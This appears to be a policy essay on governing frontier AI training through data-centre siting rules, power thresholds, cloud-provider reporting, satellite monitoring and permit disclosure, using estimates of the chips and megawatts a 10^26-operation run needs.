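Conditions attached to land, power and chips bind a developer only if it needs a site large enough to fall under them. A frontier AI company needs several large sites to do research and serve customers, but a single training run needs much less and may fit in a building too small for most siting rules to cover or for outside researchers to find.

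### How large a site does one run need?

*Certified Safe* proposes a threshold of 10^26 operations. To complete a run of that size in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips must together perform about 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run needs about 29,000 of them. Each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. The total is roughly 40 MW of IT power, or a little over 50 MW with cooling, which is below the 75 MW at which Texas's rules for large connections start.

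Newer chips need less power for the same work. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) rate Nvidia's B200 and B300 as equal to about 2.5 H100s each, or 10^15 useful operations a second. At that speed, the run would need about 11,600 chips. With 72 chips in each 100-kilowatt rack, they would fill 161 racks and draw about 16 MW, or 21 MW with cooling.

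These figures are idealised and assume a site full of identical chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one working site has the capacity of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW of IT power. At that ratio the run would need about 34 MW, which is more than the idealised figure partly because the site still uses several older kinds of chip. On the other hand, Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process up to twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed in the 4 × 10^14 figure. A developer willing to wait 200 days could also halve the power.

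The thresholds in existing and proposed rules vary so much that some would cover such a site easily and others would miss it.

| Rule | Threshold | Site with H100s (40 MW IT) | Site with current chips (16 MW IT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's national planning route (draft policy) | 100 MW of IT load | Below | Below |
| Texas rules for large connections | 75 MW | Below | Below |
| Draft US registration for grid reliability | 20 MW of connected load | Above | Barely above, with cooling |
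| Singapore's operating licence | 10 MW for computing equipment | Above | Above |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, sites used only by their owner | 10 MW of IT load | Above | Above |

Officials chose these thresholds with grids, planning caseloads and outages in mind. Each new generation of chips also allows more training within a fixed number of megawatts, so a threshold that worked when a legislature passed it would gradually stop working.

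### Anthropic's training figures

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had usually been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Before this disclosure, one answer to the calculation above was that frontier runs had far exceeded 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is five times that figure.

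The figure covers all of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This stage can matter a lot. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

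Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's largest models did exceed that figure. Nobody outside Anthropic can check, because AI companies generally keep these numbers secret. But Anthropic does not obviously gain from the disclosure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. Since June Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

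A training run of 10^25 operations over 100 days needs about 1,200 current chips in 16 racks, drawing 1.6 MW. A siting rule that covered every site drawing at least 1.6 MW would include many data centres unrelated to frontier AI, and inspectors would spend most of their time at them. A power threshold can therefore identify large campuses, but it is a poor measure of how much training takes place.

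backslashN thinks the news is very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since unmonitored ones may already be big enough to be dangerous. Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities take. If a leading model needed 3 × 10^26 operations and better methods have since cut that to a third, copying it still takes 10^26, and the next leading model takes more. The disagreement is partly about timing. Even on Nesov's view, the computing needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling.

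### Why the large campuses still matter

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. One training run is a bad guide to how much of it a company needs. At the Epoch AI prices used for the English campus, 16 MW of IT power would power about $480 million of computing hardware. If the hardware lasts four years, a 100-day run uses up about $33 million of its value. Electricity, buildings and the cloud provider's profit would make the run several times more expensive, but it would still be a small part of what Anthropic spends. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

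Much of the rest goes on experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate a proposed disclosure scheme with a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its computing to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Anthropic has begun to publish its own figures, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Large sites also let a company try more ideas at once. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month.

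Siting controls have a fair chance of covering the few companies that advance the frontier, because discovering better training methods takes a large campus. They are much less likely to cover a developer that learns those methods from published papers, former employees or theft, since it may not need a large campus to use them.

A rule could address part of this problem by basing its threshold on the company's total capacity instead of each building's. For instance, it could cover every site where a company trains models once the capacity the company owns and rents passes a set level. A 16 MW hall would then be covered if Anthropic used it but exempt if a hospital did. A developer behind the leaders with a single small site would still be exempt.

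### Moving, renting and splitting

The simplest way to avoid a siting rule is to build where it does not apply. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the top 60 sites were in China in July 2026. A US federal law would therefore cover most of the largest campuses, and American export terms give the US government some influence over others. A state law is easier to avoid, as xAI's turbines just across the Mississippi state line suggest.

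Countries with much smaller sites can still train powerful models. Cottier and Bye estimate that the working part of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. On the same assumptions as before, it could complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks. An agreement that covered only gigawatt campuses would exclude it.

Renting space or chips in an existing building avoids the planning stage, since the building already has permission and a grid connection. There is plenty to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-supplied developers had access to less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents by July 2026, and a 100-day run of 10^26 operations would occupy less than a thousandth of it. The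 supplier is the obvious place for a control here because, unlike a planning authority, it knows who is paying and can see how heavily they use the chips.

Splitting a project to avoid regulation is an old problem. A developer that wants 120 MW in Texas could in principle propose two 60 MW sites, each below the 75 MW threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar trick with cloud providers, in which a developer divides one run among several of them so that none sees enough to report. It compares this to a bank customer making many small deposits to avoid anti-money-laundering checks. Banks respond by adding related deposits together, and English courts take a similar approach to developers who split a project to escape an environmental assessment.

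Adding sites together requires a definition of a site. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or facility operator and stand near each other, usually within 10 km, whether or not a network connects them. That works for a list, but a developer could avoid a law based on it by putting the second building 11 km away. A better legal test would be whether the buildings are under common control and can work on the same model. Some projects are already hard to classify, and this can happen without any attempt at evasion. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a description of Meta's 691 MW Prometheus site in Ohio as a combination of weatherproof tents, rented space and Meta's own buildings.

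### Training across several sites

If several small sites could train a model as well as one large site, a threshold for each site would lose most of its effect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between two cases that people often confuse: a company linking a few of its own data centres, and many owners pooling scattered machines over the internet.

Companies already train models across multiple data centres. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* cites Google's statement that it trained Gemini this way. Google arranged its chips in groups of 4,096, put a complete copy of the model on each group, and had the groups work in step within and between data centres. In 2025 Nvidia announced networking equipment for linking distant sites. It has also proposed changing its communications software so that chips in different data centres can work together, which Lockwood takes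 as a strong sign that the technique is becoming mainstream.

The main obstacle is the amount of data the sites must exchange. Each copy of the model learns from a different batch of text, and the sites then combine the resulting corrections before starting the next batch. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the corrections come to about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them once would take under two minutes over a 100-gigabit link, but about two days over a home connection with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Training requires a great many of these exchanges.

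Distance is not a great barrier to training a model across several sites if the links between them are good enough. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* judged it technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites. Each site would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect them. Even at an assumed $100,000 per kilometre, the fibre would cost $480 million, while data centres on this scale cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

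The sites in that plan would average about 435 MW, far above every threshold in the table, so spreading out a run of this size helps a company find electricity but doesn't hide the run. It also makes security more expensive. If each site needed ten armed posts around the clock, as American nuclear plants do, the 23 sites would need about 970 guards, while one campus might need only 42. A smaller run of 10^26 operations could fit at one site below the Texas threshold, and dividing it among a few sites would put each below 10 MW.

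Training over the internet is much further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's this way would take 5,000 years with the simplest method. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis have cut the traffic between machines enough to train models with billions of parameters, partly by letting each machine work alone for longer before it shares results. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the largest model that start-ups had trained this way across continents had 10 billion parameters, about 1.5% as many as DeepSeek's.

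*Distributed and Decentralised Training* says it is unclear whether such training can keep up with the frontier. If it did, no single breaker or substation could stop a run, which the paper calls the "no off-switch" problem. The review of hardware governance warns that within a decade outsiders could be unable to detect frontier training by physical means.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in March 2025, found less cause for concern. It argued that a handful of companies own most of the chips, so a government can track their purchases wherever the chips end up, and that cloud providers could share information to catch a customer who splits a training run between them. That still seems right. Its other argument, that each of the separate data centres would be too big to keep secret, is now weaker because it assumed larger runs than those Kaplan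 describes.

### What permits and satellite images show

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and older databases, then buys satellite images of them. Its analysts tell a data centre from a warehouse by the cooling equipment outside the buildings, the rows of backup generators and the substation. While looking for one part of Prometheus, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

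To estimate capacity, they count the cooling units and measure their fans. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the heat each unit can remove. Then:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, seven towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building stated the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 MW. The analysts estimate computing capacity from the IT power and the chips the owner was probably buying at the time.

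An estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI at first calculated 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooler for another. Using several sources together is much safer. Six separate estimates for each building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

Permits are often the best guide to a site's future, but local governments differ in what they publish, and many countries publish little. Cottier and Bye relied mainly on images and estimates of Huawei's chip sales to study the site at Horinger. They could tell that buildings were operating because they saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and coloured blurs where fans had moved while the satellite took its picture. But they could narrow the site's computing capacity only to between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents.

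Small sites are the largest gap. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. People studying satellite images would be unlikely to notice 161 racks in a rented hall, although someone would almost certainly notice a new gigawatt campus before it opened.

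### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checked public statements about two sites against satellite images. The first was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. When its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, an image from the day before showed disturbed ground and a marked perimeter, so the claim was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame did not appear to be nearing completion until August. Khazna had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving a date of December 2026 for the first phase.

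Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", and builders everywhere announce optimistic dates. But a regulator that relied on press releases to time its inspections would have arrived more than a year early. A site that opened ahead of its announced date would be a worse problem, because it might begin training before anyone had inspected it.

Campaigners photographed xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis from a hired aeroplane and found 35 gas turbines without permits. A later permit allowed 15. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, which is some evidence that the company was keeping to its limit.

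The local utility had published a satellite image marking two of the site's substations, one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. Later images showed a third substation about the size of the second, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility confirmed that figure in May 2025.

Satellite images show construction better than they show what a finished site does. Clouds can block the view, a recent high-resolution picture can cost several thousand dollars, and the federation doubts that analysts could reliably find even large data centres without knowing roughly where to look. Heat-sensing satellites may help show whether a building is running. One launched in March 2026 can pick out details as small as 3.5 metres. Telling training from serving would still require records and on-site inspection.

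### Confidentiality agreements and public records

In the United States, developers often ask local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before they reveal who will use a site. They want to keep land prices down and hide their plans from competitors, and a county hoping for investment has little reason to refuse. Residents may learn the user's name only just before the vote, or after it. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to keep a newspaper from seeing how much water Google used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. It dropped the case the following year, and the records showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water.

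This is harder in England, where planning applications go on a public register, but the applicant may be a property developer with no duty to name the tenant.

These confidentiality agreements could obstruct AI oversight. A council can hardly ask a security agency how to protect a frontier training facility if its officers have promised not to tell anyone what the building is for. The layout may be fixed by the time the company's name becomes public. Legislators could solve this without making every negotiation public by allowing officials to inform a security agency or an AI regulator despite any confidentiality agreement.

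Publishing everything could help saboteurs. Applications for air permits sometimes include blueprints, which could help someone choose a target as well as help researchers estimate a site's capacity. The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf will strengthen operators' case for keeping such drawings out of public files.

Developers have a weaker case for hiding the basic facts about a site. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can buy a satellite image that shows the halls, generators and substation, and the federation points out that images taken during construction can even suggest how the racks will be arranged. Removing the site's total power or number of generators from a permit would do little to stop a hostile state, which has its own satellites, but it would make it much harder for researchers and residents to catch discrepancies like those they found at Ajman and Memphis. Cable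 routes, guard posts, alarm systems and the wiring of shutdown controls are worth keeping secret because an attacker cannot easily see them from above.

A government could keep two versions of the file. The public version would give the owner, total power, generators and expected opening date. A confidential version, open to the regulator and the security agencies, would add the drawings, the capacity of each hall and the name of every company renting a large block of chips. Landlords and cloud providers would have to update it whenever a tenant changed, using information they already hold for billing. The confidential version would cover the rented 16 MW hall as well as the gigawatt campus.
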